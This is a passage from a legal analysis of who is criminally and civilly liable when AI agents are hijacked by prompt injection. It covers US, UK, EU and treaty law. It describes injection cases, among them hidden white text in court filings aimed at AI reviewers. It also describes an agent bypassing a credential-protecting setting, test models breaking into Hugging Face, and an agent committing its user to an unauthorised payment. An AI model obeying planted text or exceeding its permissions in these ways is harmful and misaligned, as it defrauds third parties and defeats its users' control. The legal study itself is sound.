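A planted English sentence may or may not count as a command. Albert and colleagues think that prompt injection fits the plain meaning of the statute's terms, which include "information," "code" and "command," and cite a court that defined them as covering anything sent to a computer to make it do something. They also describe a case in which Boston's transit authority sued to stop students from giving a talk on how to ride the subway free. At a 2008 hearing, the judge suggested reading "information" narrowly, as something technical like code or commands. The case settled without an opinion. White text on a white background is closer to a command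 than the students' talk was, because it is meant for a machine rather than for people.

An injector could also raise a free-speech defence. Albert and colleagues think it unlikely that a charge based on a plain English prompt would be narrow enough to satisfy the First Amendment. But they note that one appeals court denied protection to instructions that users were meant to follow mechanically, and a planted instruction fits that description quite well.

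The damage requirement excludes more hijacks. The Act defines damage as impairment to the "integrity or availability" of data, a program, a system or information. Deleting files qualifies, but courts have generally held that copying confidential information does not. The court in Pulte Homes accepted that a flood of messages can count, but a few phishing emails would hardly impair the firm's mailbox. The offence therefore applies much more readily to an injector who orders destruction than to one who steals payslips or sends phishing links.

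Albert and colleagues also argue that the innocent user may be the one who transmits the planted text to the model. That objection seems weaker, because the offence covers anyone who "causes" a transmission. *United States v. Morris* (1991) supports the same conclusion. The appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) cites the case in discussing AI systems that break into computers on their own. Morris's case is closer to an injection, since he and the injector each wrote instructions for other people's machines to carry out. However, Morris's program followed fixed code, while an agent might have ignored the text.

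### A shopping agent in the Ninth Circuit

The most relevant ruling on who accesses a computer through an AI agent is *Amazon v. Perplexity*. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, whose optional agent, the Assistant, can shop for the user. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating Amazon's site. Only the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon.

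Amazon told Perplexity that its agents were not welcome. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), Perplexity chose not to use an identifying signal that would have let Amazon block the Assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the federal Act and its California equivalent. In March 2026, a district judge granted a preliminary injunction, which applies while a case continues, but Ballard Spahr (2026) reports that stays kept it from taking effect.

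On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the injunction. It held that the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers. The Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and the court called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Perplexity received screenshots and sent back instructions, but its own servers never entered Amazon's. The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguities in criminal law in the defendant's favour. It worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain access.

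The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether Perplexity lacked authorisation or whether Amazon had suffered the $5,000 loss that a civil claim requires, and that the case continues in the lower court. The judges also left open other kinds of claim. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) adds that the result could change if a company had more control over its agent, or if the company's servers communicated directly with the website.

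The case involved no injector, so its implications for one have to be inferred. The defence would argue that Perplexity's servers guided the Assistant through Amazon's site, and even that did not count as access, whereas the office injector sent one email and never communicated with the firm's calendar. On this reading, the employee accessed the calendar and was entitled to, so nobody committed the access offence. The rule of lenity would also help the defence.

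The prosecution would stress who directed the tool. The court attributed access to the user because the Assistant was carrying out the user's task. When a planted instruction takes over, the tool carries out the injector's task, so the access should be attributed to the injector. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) supports this reading with a test that asks "whose errand" the agent was running, because delegated authority extends only as far as the purpose for which it was granted. The test is about companies like Perplexity that might exploit a user's login for their own ends, but an injector does so more plainly.

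The prosecution's reading is more persuasive. The court wanted to avoid turning ordinary shoppers into criminals and stretching a hacking law to cover a commercial dispute. A man who secretly directs a firm's agent to search its files is much closer to the hacker Congress had in mind. Still, the court examined the path of the messages closely, and a trial judge might feel bound to do the same. California's law is better worded for prosecutors because it also covers "causing to be accessed". The Ninth Circuit said the question under that law was who accessed the computer or caused the access, and in a hijack that is clearly the injector.

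### Acting through an unknowing instrument

Criminal law has long held that when a person commits a criminal act without knowing what they are doing, whoever got them to do it is guilty as the principal offender, as though he had done it himself. Lawyers call the unknowing person an "innocent agent", where "agent" means a human being. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) recounts the old English case of *Saunders and Archer*. Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she handed it to their child without knowing about the poison. The child died, and the court convicted Saunders of murder.

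The employee in the office case is in a similar position to the wife, having started the agent without knowing about the hidden text. But the agent then carried out most of the actions. Krook's examples concern people hired by an AI agent, who each perform a harmless-looking part of a crime, such as buying fertiliser or a backpack. The doctrine is less necessary when the intermediary is software. Courts normally hold people responsible for their own decisions, so they need the doctrine to explain why someone earlier in the chain is guilty. Krook observes that AI has no legal personhood, no capacity to act in the legal sense and no guilty mind. There is therefore no other potential offender to consider, and the agent can be treated as the injector's tool, as the apple was Saunders's.

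Krook nevertheless finds a "responsibility gap". He considers four parties in each of five scenarios and finds clear guilt in only one of the 20 outcomes, where a user orders the crime. But his scenario of an agent that goes beyond its user's instructions covers both third-party attacks and errors by the model, and he assesses the user, the agent, the developer and any people the agent hires, but not the third party. In a hijack, the third party is the one who wanted the crime, so the gap is smaller than his count suggests.

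Under US federal law, 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), a person who "willfully causes an act to be done" is punishable as a principal if the act would be a federal offence when "directly performed by him or another". The text doesn't require a human intermediary. Courts have mostly applied it to people who used other people, so extending it to someone who used an AI agent is an inference from the wording.

The rule would help the prosecutor in the case of the stolen payslips. If the injector had opened the firm's mailbox and taken them himself, he would have committed the access offence. Because he caused an agent to do it, the prosecutor could avoid arguing about whether he "accessed" anything in the Ninth Circuit's sense. The defence would reply that the agent's access was authorised and that nobody can cause a crime that never took place. But liability under § 2(b) depends on whether the act would have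 been an offence if the injector had performed it directly, which seems to answer the point. The defence also gains little from the fact that the agent could have ignored the planted text, since Saunders was guilty even though his wife could have kept the apple.

An agent may also do more than the injector asked. In PromptArmor's demonstration, the agent found its own way past a setting that protected the credentials. That step served the planted instruction, so it shouldn't help an attacker's defence. The defence would be stronger if an agent told to forward one payslip deleted the whole payroll, because the injector would have caused the deletion without intending it. Krook suggests that a user who orders one crime is also responsible for a larger crime of the same kind if the user foresaw it as possible. He relies on an older English rule for accomplices, which the UK Supreme Court abandoned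 in *R v Jogee* (2016). Foresight is now only evidence of intent.

### Britain and the Budapest Convention

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 avoids much of the trouble over access. Its basic offence applies to a person who "causes a computer to perform any function" with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Authorisation depends on the accused person's own permission, so the agent's valid login doesn't matter. Securing access includes using a program or data, so the office injector appears to be guilty because he made the agent use the calendar, even though he never saw it. He need not have had a particular computer in mind.

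Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act, the person who planted the instruction may be guilty even if the model ignores it, because the offence of unauthorised access doesn't require the access to succeed. In the United States, the prosecutor would have to charge an attempt. A more serious British offence applies to people who seek unauthorised access to commit a further crime, such as fraud. Another applies to people who do an unauthorised act intending to impair a computer or its data, or being reckless about whether it will. That offence also covers causing such an act to be done, so planting an instruction to delete files should qualify.

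English fraud law also covers lies told to machines. Under the Fraud Act 2006, a false representation can count when someone submits it to a system that responds to communications "with or without human intervention". So if the owner of the website that told coding agents to buy a $3 licence was dishonest and meant to gain by the lie, it shouldn't matter that no human read it.

The Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, requires its member states to create similar offences. Its article on computer-related fraud covers anyone who, with dishonest intent to gain, causes "a loss of property" through "any input" of computer data or through interference with a system. The theft from Grok's wallet fits this well, because the attacker got the tokens moved by posting a message. The article on data interference covers damaging, deleting or altering data "without right",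 and the article on system interference requires "serious hindering" of a computer system. A prosecutor can't charge anyone under the treaty itself, so the wording of each country's law still matters.

The table applies these laws to four hijacks. Each entry is an inference from the wording, and assumes that the prosecution can prove intent.

| What the injector makes the agent do | US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | UK Computer Misuse Act | Budapest Convention |
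|---|---|---|---|
| Send phishing messages to the firm's clients | Weak, since he takes no data from the firm and damages nothing | Unauthorised access with intent to commit fraud | Illegal access; computer-related fraud if a client loses property |
| Forward payslips to him | Access offence, if the agent's access counts as his | Unauthorised access | Illegal access |
| Delete the firm's files | Damage offence | Unauthorised act intended to impair data | Data interference |
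| Transfer cryptocurrency to him | Access in furtherance of fraud, if the agent's access counts as his | Unauthorised access with intent to commit a further crime | Computer-related fraud |

A drawback of the British wording is that the basic offence requires no harm, so it might cover a prankster who makes strangers' assistants write a silly poem. Khanna's proposal for the American law is riskier. He would extend "exceeds authorized access" to cases in which someone compels an authorised system to act outside its user's objectives. That would bring back some of the inquiry into purposes that *Van Buren* rejected, and leave unclear whether the injector or the innocent user had exceeded their access. Making it an offence to knowingly cause unauthorised access would solve the problem more directly.

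The word "knowingly" matters for businesses that write text for other people's agents. In its messages, Alibaba Cloud asked agents for details of their users' computers, which could amount to seeking access to data. But the company could say it believed it was entitled to ask its customers for security information, and a prosecutor would have to prove it knew otherwise. The seller in the experiment by Wang and colleagues is further from a crime. On its page, the seller told the agent to use the information the agent had about the user, but the seller never received any of that information, and users had given the agent their notes so that it could advise them.

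### When a user or operator could be guilty

An employee who writes the hidden email and then sets the agent to work is as guilty as an outsider who plants the instruction. An innocent employee should have a good defence, even though under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning the user accesses whatever the agent opens. If a planted instruction makes the agent find a supplier's password and log in to the supplier's system, the employee may have "accessed" that system without authorisation. But the Act punishes only intentional access, and the employee knew nothing about the login.

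Users take a different risk when they send agents to websites that forbid them. In a comment published with *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking claims against Perplexity's users. After *Van Buren*, breaking a site's terms of service shouldn't be a crime by itself. Wu argues that blocking a particular tool is also just a contractual limit written in code, since the user's login still works. But the Supreme Court left open whether such limits count as gates.

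An operator's legal position can change if it learns of the hijack during the incident. If a client tells the firm about the fake links and the firm's managers leave the agent running, they can no longer claim ignorance of the later messages. Knowledge alone would still not be enough for most fraud charges, since the managers had no wish to deceive anyone. They would be at much greater legal risk if they profited from the hijack and chose to let it continue.

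Recklessness means consciously taking an unjustified risk, and on its own it rarely makes an operator guilty of hacking. The US Act punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this offence could apply to a company that tests a powerful hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the outside world, as OpenAI did before its models broke into Hugging Face. But the access must be intentional even if the damage is only reckless, and OpenAI meant its models to attack test systems, not Hugging Face. Their examples don't remove this difficulty. Besides Morris, Cohen and colleagues cite a carmaker whose remote update damaged a vehicle's system, but the carmaker meant to send the update. They acknowledge that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes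 the intrusion.

A firm that carelessly gives its office agent too much access has an even stronger defence, because it never asked for an attack on anyone. The British offence of reckless impairment wouldn't change this, because it requires the accused to know that the act is unauthorised. Civil law mainly deals with this kind of carelessness.

Wilful blindness can substitute for knowledge. In US law it generally requires a person to believe that a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Someone who had only read a general warning that agents are vulnerable to injection would not meet that standard. A manager might well meet it by telling staff, after several complaints about fake links, to switch off the agent's logs so that nobody could check. Krook makes a similar point about hired workers who suspect a crime and decide not to ask.

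Developers and model vendors are usually less likely than operators to be guilty of a crime. They know that some customers' agents will obey planted text, but they don't intend any particular theft. Krook thinks a developer who foresaw an attack and built in no safety features could be charged with criminal negligence, though he notes that courts are reluctant to punish failures to act.

The model can't be guilty, because it is not a person under the US Act and doesn't have a guilty mind in the legal sense. Some scholars would give AI agents a form of legal personhood, as the law does for companies. Krook replies that punishment would not work. If a court punished one instance of a model, the user could open a new chat and repeat the crime. Punishing the whole model would affect every instance that had done nothing wrong. In a hijack, punishing the model would also mean punishing the tool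 when the person who used it might be available for trial.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, may bring more of these questions to court. Cohen and colleagues report that the order directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to illegally access or damage computers, including by "employing AI agents". That phrase could cover an injector who uses someone else's agent. But the order doesn't change the elements of any offence, so a prosecutor would still have to prove access or damage.

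### Sanctions for hidden text in court filings

Neither Khanna nor Albert and colleagues cite a prosecution for planting an instruction. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) describes two courts that punished people for doing so, but neither case was criminal. On 6 August 2026, a Connecticut judge sanctioned Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in a civil suit, for filings that contained white text on a white background telling any AI that reviewed them to agree with him and grant his requests. The judge had noticed odd blank spaces in the printed filings. Elliott lost the right to file electronically and must now file on paper and in person. In May, a Brazilian court had fined two lawyers 10 percent of the value of their claim for hidden instructions aimed at the court's AI system, and referred them for discipline.

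These cases were easier than a prosecution would be because the judges could rely on the duties that people owe to a court and didn't have to decide whether anyone had accessed or damaged a computer. They also knew whose filings contained the text. But the Connecticut judge had to consider Elliott's state of mind, and found the conduct deliberate rather than negligent. Concealment is good evidence of deliberate conduct in a criminal case too. The office injector would have trouble explaining why he typed an instruction in white text on a white background if he didn't expect a machine to follow it without a person noticing.

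## Civil liability of operators, developers and users

Convicting the man who planted the hidden text wouldn't repay the clients who typed their passwords into his page. He may have spent the money or live in a country that won't extradite him, and in many cases the attacker is never found. The clients will therefore look for a defendant who can be found and is insured, which could be the firm that ran the office agent, the developer that sold it, or the vendor that trained the model. They could sue these companies even though none of them intended harm, because most civil claims don't require intent to harm.

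The injector deceived the firm too, but the firm can still be liable to the other victims if it was careless towards them, even though a criminal did the damage. In the English case of *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left a client's house unlocked while he went to fetch wallpaper, and a thief stole jewellery. The court made the decorator pay, although he gained nothing from the theft, because the point of locking the door was to keep thieves out.

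The usual claim is negligence. A client has to show that the firm owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable firm would have, and that this caused a kind of loss the law compensates.

### When a stranger's crime is no excuse

American courts don't generally require people to protect strangers from criminals, but they make an exception for someone whose own conduct gives the criminal the opportunity. Under Section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, if conduct is negligent partly because someone else is likely to take advantage of it, the defendant remains liable when someone does, even if that person commits a crime. The main reason to limit an office agent's access is that a stranger's text might misdirect it, so a firm that set no limits would struggle to argue that such a text was unforeseeable.

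The firm is also more closely involved than the decorator was, because its own software wrote and sent the phishing messages, whereas the thief carried off the jewellery himself. The firm would have a better defence if the injector had relied on something nobody could have expected, such as an unknown flaw in the mail server that switched off the firm's approval step.

In data security, too, companies have faced charges for failing to prevent attacks by third parties. In 2003 the clothing company Guess settled charges brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, after a visitor to Guess's website used SQL injection to read customers' credit-card numbers. The FTC alleged that the attack was well known and that simple, publicly available measures would have prevented it. Guess agreed to set up a security programme and have outsiders assess it.

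The hotel company Wyndham fought a similar case. According to the FTC, hackers entered its network three times in 2008 and 2009 and took the payment details of more than 619,000 customers. Wyndham argued that a business doesn't treat its customers unfairly when criminals victimise the business itself. In 2015 a federal appeals court rejected the argument, citing section 449. The court explained that a company can be liable for foreseeable harm even when somebody else caused it more directly.

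Neither case gives the clients a claim of their own, because only the FTC can enforce the statute. Guess also settled without a ruling, and the case against it relied on a broken promise to encrypt the data. But a court hearing a negligence claim would face the same argument about an intervening criminal, and would have good reason to answer it the same way.

### A known danger with no complete cure

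Prompt injection has no standard fix like the one available to Guess, and vendors say so. Blockchain News reports that Anthropic says its layered defences are not foolproof.

A client would argue that the hijack was foreseeable, because the firm connected its mailbox to software that was known to be open to misdirection by strangers. The firm would answer that the law requires only reasonable care, and that no buyer could have made an agent immune to hijacking.

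The firm's answer works against a claim that it should have stopped the agent from obeying the email, but it is much weaker against a claim that it should have limited what the agent could do after obeying. It also would not be enough for the firm to show that other small firms set up their agents the same way. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court found tugboats unfit because they had no radios to receive storm warnings, even though most tugs had none.

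How much care is reasonable depends partly on cost. Judge Learned Hand gave a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the loss and L its size. If a precaution reduces the probability without removing it, P is the size of the reduction.

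Suppose an approval step would cost the firm $20,000 a year, mostly in employees' time, and would cut the yearly chance of a $1 million loss from 5 percent to 1 percent. The expected saving is (0.05 − 0.01) × $1,000,000 = $40,000 a year, twice the cost, so omitting the step looks negligent. The $1 million includes the clients' losses. The firm would pay the whole cost of the step, but its clients would get much of the benefit, which may be why the firm never adopted one.

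If employees approve half of the bad messages without reading them, the saving falls to about $20,000, which barely covers the cost of the step. The result can also change if a cheaper precaution is available. Suppose that blocking links forwarded from one outsider to another would cost $5,000 a year and would by itself cut the chance of the loss to 2 percent.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Remaining chance of loss | Expected loss | Cost plus expected loss |
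|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 5% | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Approval step | $20,000 | 1% | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Block on forwarded links | $5,000 | 2% | $20,000 | $25,000 |
| Both | $25,000 | 1% | $10,000 | $35,000 |

A firm that had installed the block would not be negligent for omitting the approval step, because the step would cost $20,000 and save only another $10,000. Juries rarely see such clear figures, but lawyers for both sides can argue along these lines.

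The client must also prove that the missing precaution would have prevented the loss. If its only failing was lacking a list of approved recipients, the firm might win, because such a list would have let these messages through.

### Losses that consist only of money

American negligence law protects people from physical injury and property damage much more readily than from purely financial loss. Under the economic loss rule, a defendant usually has no duty to protect strangers from such loss. California's Supreme Court applied the rule in 2019 against businesses that had lost income because of a huge gas leak nearby.

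The rule is a serious obstacle for victims of phishing. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan gives the example of a sales agent that malfunctions and defrauds a consumer because its developer was negligent. Under existing doctrine, no one, including the developer, would be liable to the consumer in negligence. Ramakrishnan calls this the "remedial black-hole problem".

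Some courts have found ways around it. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that an employer had a duty to protect personal data it had required its staff to provide, even though thieves took the data and the losses were financial. The office firm never held its clients' passwords, so a client would have to argue that the firm created a similar danger by letting text from strangers direct its mail.

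A client who has a contract with the firm is better placed, particularly if the false message asks for a payment. In another case from 2018, a hacker broke into the email account of a manager at an Ohio car dealership and sent false payment instructions to a buyer, also a dealership. The buyer wired the hacker about $736,000 for 20 vehicles. A federal appeals court sent the case back to the trial judge to decide how far each dealership had failed to take ordinary care and divide the loss accordingly. The office agent's messages also came from the right address, so this may be the closest American precedent.

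Even a client who wins may not recover all their losses. If a jury assigns 80 percent of the blame to the injector and 20 percent to the firm, some states would make the firm pay only its 20 percent. Other states follow a rule that a defendant who failed to guard against a particular crime must also pay the criminal's share. That rule makes more sense for hijacks, because a firm should not owe less on account of the misconduct it should have guarded against.

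### An agent acting outside its task

An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was not careless. The clients might argue that the firm is liable for its software agent in the same way. FKKS, a law firm, expects American courts to ask whether the person or company that deployed the agent authorised what it did. Authority can be actual, as when a user's settings permit an action, or apparent, when a business gives outsiders good reason to believe that the agent acts for it. The clients had such a reason, because the phishing messages came from the firm's real address and mentioned real meetings.

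The same question arises when no attacker has injected instructions. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) recounts how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. Heyneman couldn't afford it, and ended up paying nearly €4,000 to attend. He had authorised the agent to seek access to the event, but not to commit him to a sponsorship of that size.

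For now, American agency law treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, much as the Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's shopping assistant. The user can still be liable for what the program does. FKKS describes a Canadian case in which an airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and held the airline liable. But the chatbot was answering a customer's question on the airline's behalf, and no criminal had interfered with it.

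Treating the agent as an employee might not help the clients anyway. If a human assistant had passed on the link from the outsider's email, believing the meeting notes were real, the assistant would have committed no fraud, and the employer would be liable only if the assistant had been careless. A court would then have to decide what counts as carelessness in software. The office agent looks careless compared with a human assistant, since none would have obeyed white text on a white background, but it may look normal compared with other agents.

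### Defective products and California's AB 316

A client could also sue the developer for selling a defective product, even without having bought anything from the developer. American courts usually call a design defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable danger. FKKS suggests that claimants will point to missing guardrails and to high-stakes actions that an agent can take without human approval. Safer designs exist. Anthropic, for instance, lists approval workflows and configurable tool permissions among its safeguards for agents.

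A product liability claim still faces two obstacles. Ramakrishnan notes that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service, and services fall under ordinary negligence. Product liability also mostly excludes purely financial loss, so it would be much more useful to a client whose hijacked home agent turned on a stove than to one whose savings disappeared.

The model's vendor is even further removed from the harm. A component supplier is generally liable only if the component is defective or the supplier helped build it into the product. It would be hard to call a model defective if it follows instructions in planted text about as often as its competitors do. A vendor would be more exposed to liability if its model were far easier to trick, as CAISI found DeepSeek's to be.

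California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". It applies to the firm, the developer and the vendor. The claimant must still prove negligence or a defect to hold any of them liable, and the defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame someone else.

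AB 316 therefore matters less for hijacks than for other failures. A firm whose agent deleted a client's files for no apparent reason can't defend itself by blaming the AI. If the agent was obeying injected instructions, the firm would blame the criminal who injected them, which the law allows. AB 316 would matter in a hijacking case if the firm argued that the model's decision to obey was a separate event for which no human should be held responsible.

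### Yao's categories and the missing injector

Yao proposes dividing liability according to how the human and the agent were working together when the harm occurred. Each kind of interaction has a counterpart in the law governing people.

| Interaction | Human counterpart | Who is likely to be liable |
|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use: the person controls each step | None needed | Whoever is liable under ordinary product rules |
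| Collaborative planning, where the person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means | An independent contractor | The developer or deployer, if it failed to limit dangerous means; the user, if they approved them |
| Collaborative planning, where the agent advises and the person acts | A professional relying on a consultant | The person, or the developer if the agent hid its uncertainty |
| Autonomous drift: the agent adopts a goal nobody gave it | An employee on a "frolic", who abandons the job for private purposes | The developer, without proof of fault |

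Yao would have a court classify a harmful step by checking the log for a goal set by a human and a chain of sub-goals or tool calls connecting that goal to the step. The court would also check whether the agent had permission for the step and whether it did something high-risk without asking first. An unauthorised step that still served the user's goal would count as collaborative planning, while a step that served a different goal would count as drift.

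None of Yao's four worked cases involves an injector, and a hijack fits the scheme badly. If hidden text told the office agent to forward payslips to a stranger, nothing would connect that to the week's meetings, so the court would call it drift and hold the developer strictly liable. If the text instead told the agent to send everyone some meeting notes, the log would show a sensible chain from the employee's request to the messages. The court would then call it collaborative planning, and the client might have to prove that somebody had failed to limit the agent. The clients' legal position would depend on how well the injector had disguised the order, which has nothing to do with what the firm or the developer did.

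The comparison with a frolic is also wrong for a hijack, because a hijacked agent resembles an employee deceived by a fraudster. That employee believes they are doing their job, whereas an employee on a frolic has stopped working for the employer. The law usually holds the employer responsible for a deceived employee's carelessness.

The scheme could accommodate hijacks if courts first asked whether the step came from someone with no right to direct the agent, and then asked who gave the agent its access and who could easily have limited it. Yao's proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard already covers much of this. It would require tamper-evident logs, as well as confirmation before any action that is irreversible, costly or likely to affect outsiders. A court could hold gaps in the logs against whoever controlled the logging, so firms would gain less by keeping no record and blaming an injector.

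### Negligence or strict liability

Scholars disagree about whether people harmed by AI should have to prove fault. Those who would keep negligence want to adapt it. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) addresses the defence that nobody could have predicted what an agent did. He argues that developers shouldn't benefit from their systems' opacity, because they choose to build opaque systems for better performance. When courts decide whether a developer owed a duty, he proposes, they should treat injuries from an agent's misalignment, malfunction or misuse as foreseeable, even if the exact sequence of events was new. Courts would still examine the facts closely when deciding breach and causation.

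This proposal would help someone physically injured by a hijacked agent, but Abungu limits it to personal injury, so it leaves out phishing and most other hijacks so far. Foreseeability is also less of a problem in these cases because the industry has published many warnings about prompt injection.

Ramakrishnan's proposals address financial loss directly. Developers would have a duty to take care not to release agents that do things which would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. This duty is hard to apply to a hijacked agent, because a human assistant who unknowingly sends a phishing link commits no crime. Ramakrishnan's alternative fits better. It would base the duty on clear expectations of safety, including those of third parties, and people reasonably expect that a firm's agent won't send them a phishing link because a stranger asked it to.

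Ramakrishnan would also let a jury infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction alone. Similarly, the Drexel law professor Anat Lior says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining its software. A developer would object that obeying an injected instruction isn't that kind of malfunction, because every current model does it sometimes.

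The argument for strict liability is based on the risk that remains after everyone has been careful. In the earlier example, a firm with an approval step still imposes an expected loss of $10,000 a year on other people. Under negligence, the victims bear that loss. Suppose the agent saves the firm $25,000 a year in labour, and the only precaution available is the approval step, which costs $20,000. The firm gains $5,000 by using the agent while others lose $10,000. Strict liability would make the firm pay for those losses, so it would stop using the agent.

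Stopping may be the wrong result if people outside the firm also benefit from the agent. If quicker replies are worth $15,000 a year to the firm's clients, the agent's total benefits exceed its harm by $10,000 (5,000 + 15,000 − 10,000). The firm would still stop using it under strict liability, because it would pay for the harm without collecting the clients' benefit. Benefits to others are central to Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they regard AI as socially useful.

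Still, the case for strict liability is stronger for hijacks than for AI harms in general. Careful firms know they are leaving some risk with outsiders, and they can buy insurance or charge more, while outsiders can do neither. Holding operators strictly liable for harm to outsiders, but not for every loss to their own customers, would capture much of the benefit while discouraging fewer useful agents.

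Liability of either kind gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose risks, which Ramakrishnan considers a serious drawback. A client suing over a hijack could quote the attack success rates in a vendor's system card, and the vendor's lawyers might then advise it to publish less.

### European product and data law

The EU imposes strict liability for defective products, and its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, unless the software is free and open-source and supplied outside a business. An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not fault.

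Several provisions seem well suited to hijacks. A court deciding whether a product was defective must consider safety-related cybersecurity requirements. Article 13 says that a manufacturer's liability isn't reduced when a third party's act also contributed to the damage, and the preamble gives the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity weakness. A manufacturer can escape liability if the science of the time couldn't have revealed the defect, but that defence has no realistic chance with a danger as well publicised as injection. Manufacturers can't exclude liability to injured people by contract. But the claimant must still show that the agent was defective, and an agent that resists most injections may be as safe as people are entitled to expect.

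The directive compensates individuals for injury, for damage to property that isn't exclusively for professional use, and for the loss of personal data files, but not for purely financial loss. Family photographs deleted by a hijacked agent fit these categories well, but the phishing at the office probably doesn't. The directive applies to manufacturers, including makers of components, so a firm that merely uses an agent isn't liable under it.

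The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. An amendment postponed this duty until 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An agent that screens CVs would be high-risk, but one that answers a small firm's mail normally wouldn't. The Act doesn't give victims a claim for damages, although a breach of its safety rules could help them prove a defect under the directive.

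European data-protection law may be more useful to the office firm's clients, whose names, addresses and appointments the hijacked agent used to deceive them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to secure personal data and lets people claim compensation for financial loss and distress when an organisation fails to do so. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a claim against Bulgaria's tax agency, from which hackers had stolen the data of millions of people. The court held that the agency had to prove its security was adequate, although the theft alone didn't show that it was inadequate. The agency also couldn't avoid liability merely because criminals had caused the damage.

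### Payments made by a hijacked agent

The user may be the only person who loses money in a hijack, as when a scam page gets a coding agent to buy a $3 licence. The user will first ask the bank for the money back, and the bank will ask whether the user authorised the payment.

In the United States, a transfer from a consumer's account is unauthorised if someone else initiated it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. The consumer's loss is then usually limited to $50 if they report it promptly. If a hijacked agent made the payment, the user would say that the injector initiated it through the agent, and the bank would say that the user initiated it because the agent is the user's tool.

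The bank can also cite the official commentary on the rules, under which a consumer who gives someone else access to an account is fully liable if that person exceeds their authority, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The drafters were thinking of relatives and colleagues, whom the consumer can choose carefully and confront afterwards. It is unclear whether courts will extend the rule to software, but the wording gives users good reason to connect their agents to a credit card instead. Separate rules for credit cards limit the user's liability to $50, and the card company can also reverse the charge.

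American firms have less protection than consumers. A bank that followed an agreed and reasonable security procedure in good faith can usually leave a business customer with the loss, unless the customer shows that the fraudster didn't work through the customer's own people or systems. A firm whose agent was hijacked would find that very hard to show.

Under European law, the bank must normally refund a payment at once if the payer didn't consent to it, and the payer bears at most €50 of the loss unless they were fraudulent or grossly negligent. A log showing that somebody used the right credentials doesn't by itself prove consent. For many online payments, the bank must also have the customer approve the exact amount and recipient. A user who taps "approve" on a payment that the agent has misdescribed has probably authorised it and so lost this protection. If the agent could pay without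 that step, the user has a better claim, though the bank may argue that giving an agent the credentials was grossly negligent.

### What contracts and insurers exclude

Contracts determine much of how liability is divided among the firm, the developer and the vendor. ConductAtlas, a service that analyses companies' terms, reads Anthropic's consumer terms as leaving users fully responsible for what Claude does on their behalf. FKKS expects businesses to demand compensation from vendors for unauthorised acts by agents, and vendors to cap their liability and insist on human oversight. A small firm has little power to negotiate these terms. If its contract caps the developer's liability at a year's fees of $3,000, the developer would owe it at most that amount towards a $1 million claim.

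These terms don't bind the clients, who never signed them, and they may not hold even between the parties that did. Anthropic has told investors that its caps on liability may not be "enforceable or adequate" for claims about autonomous agents, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*.

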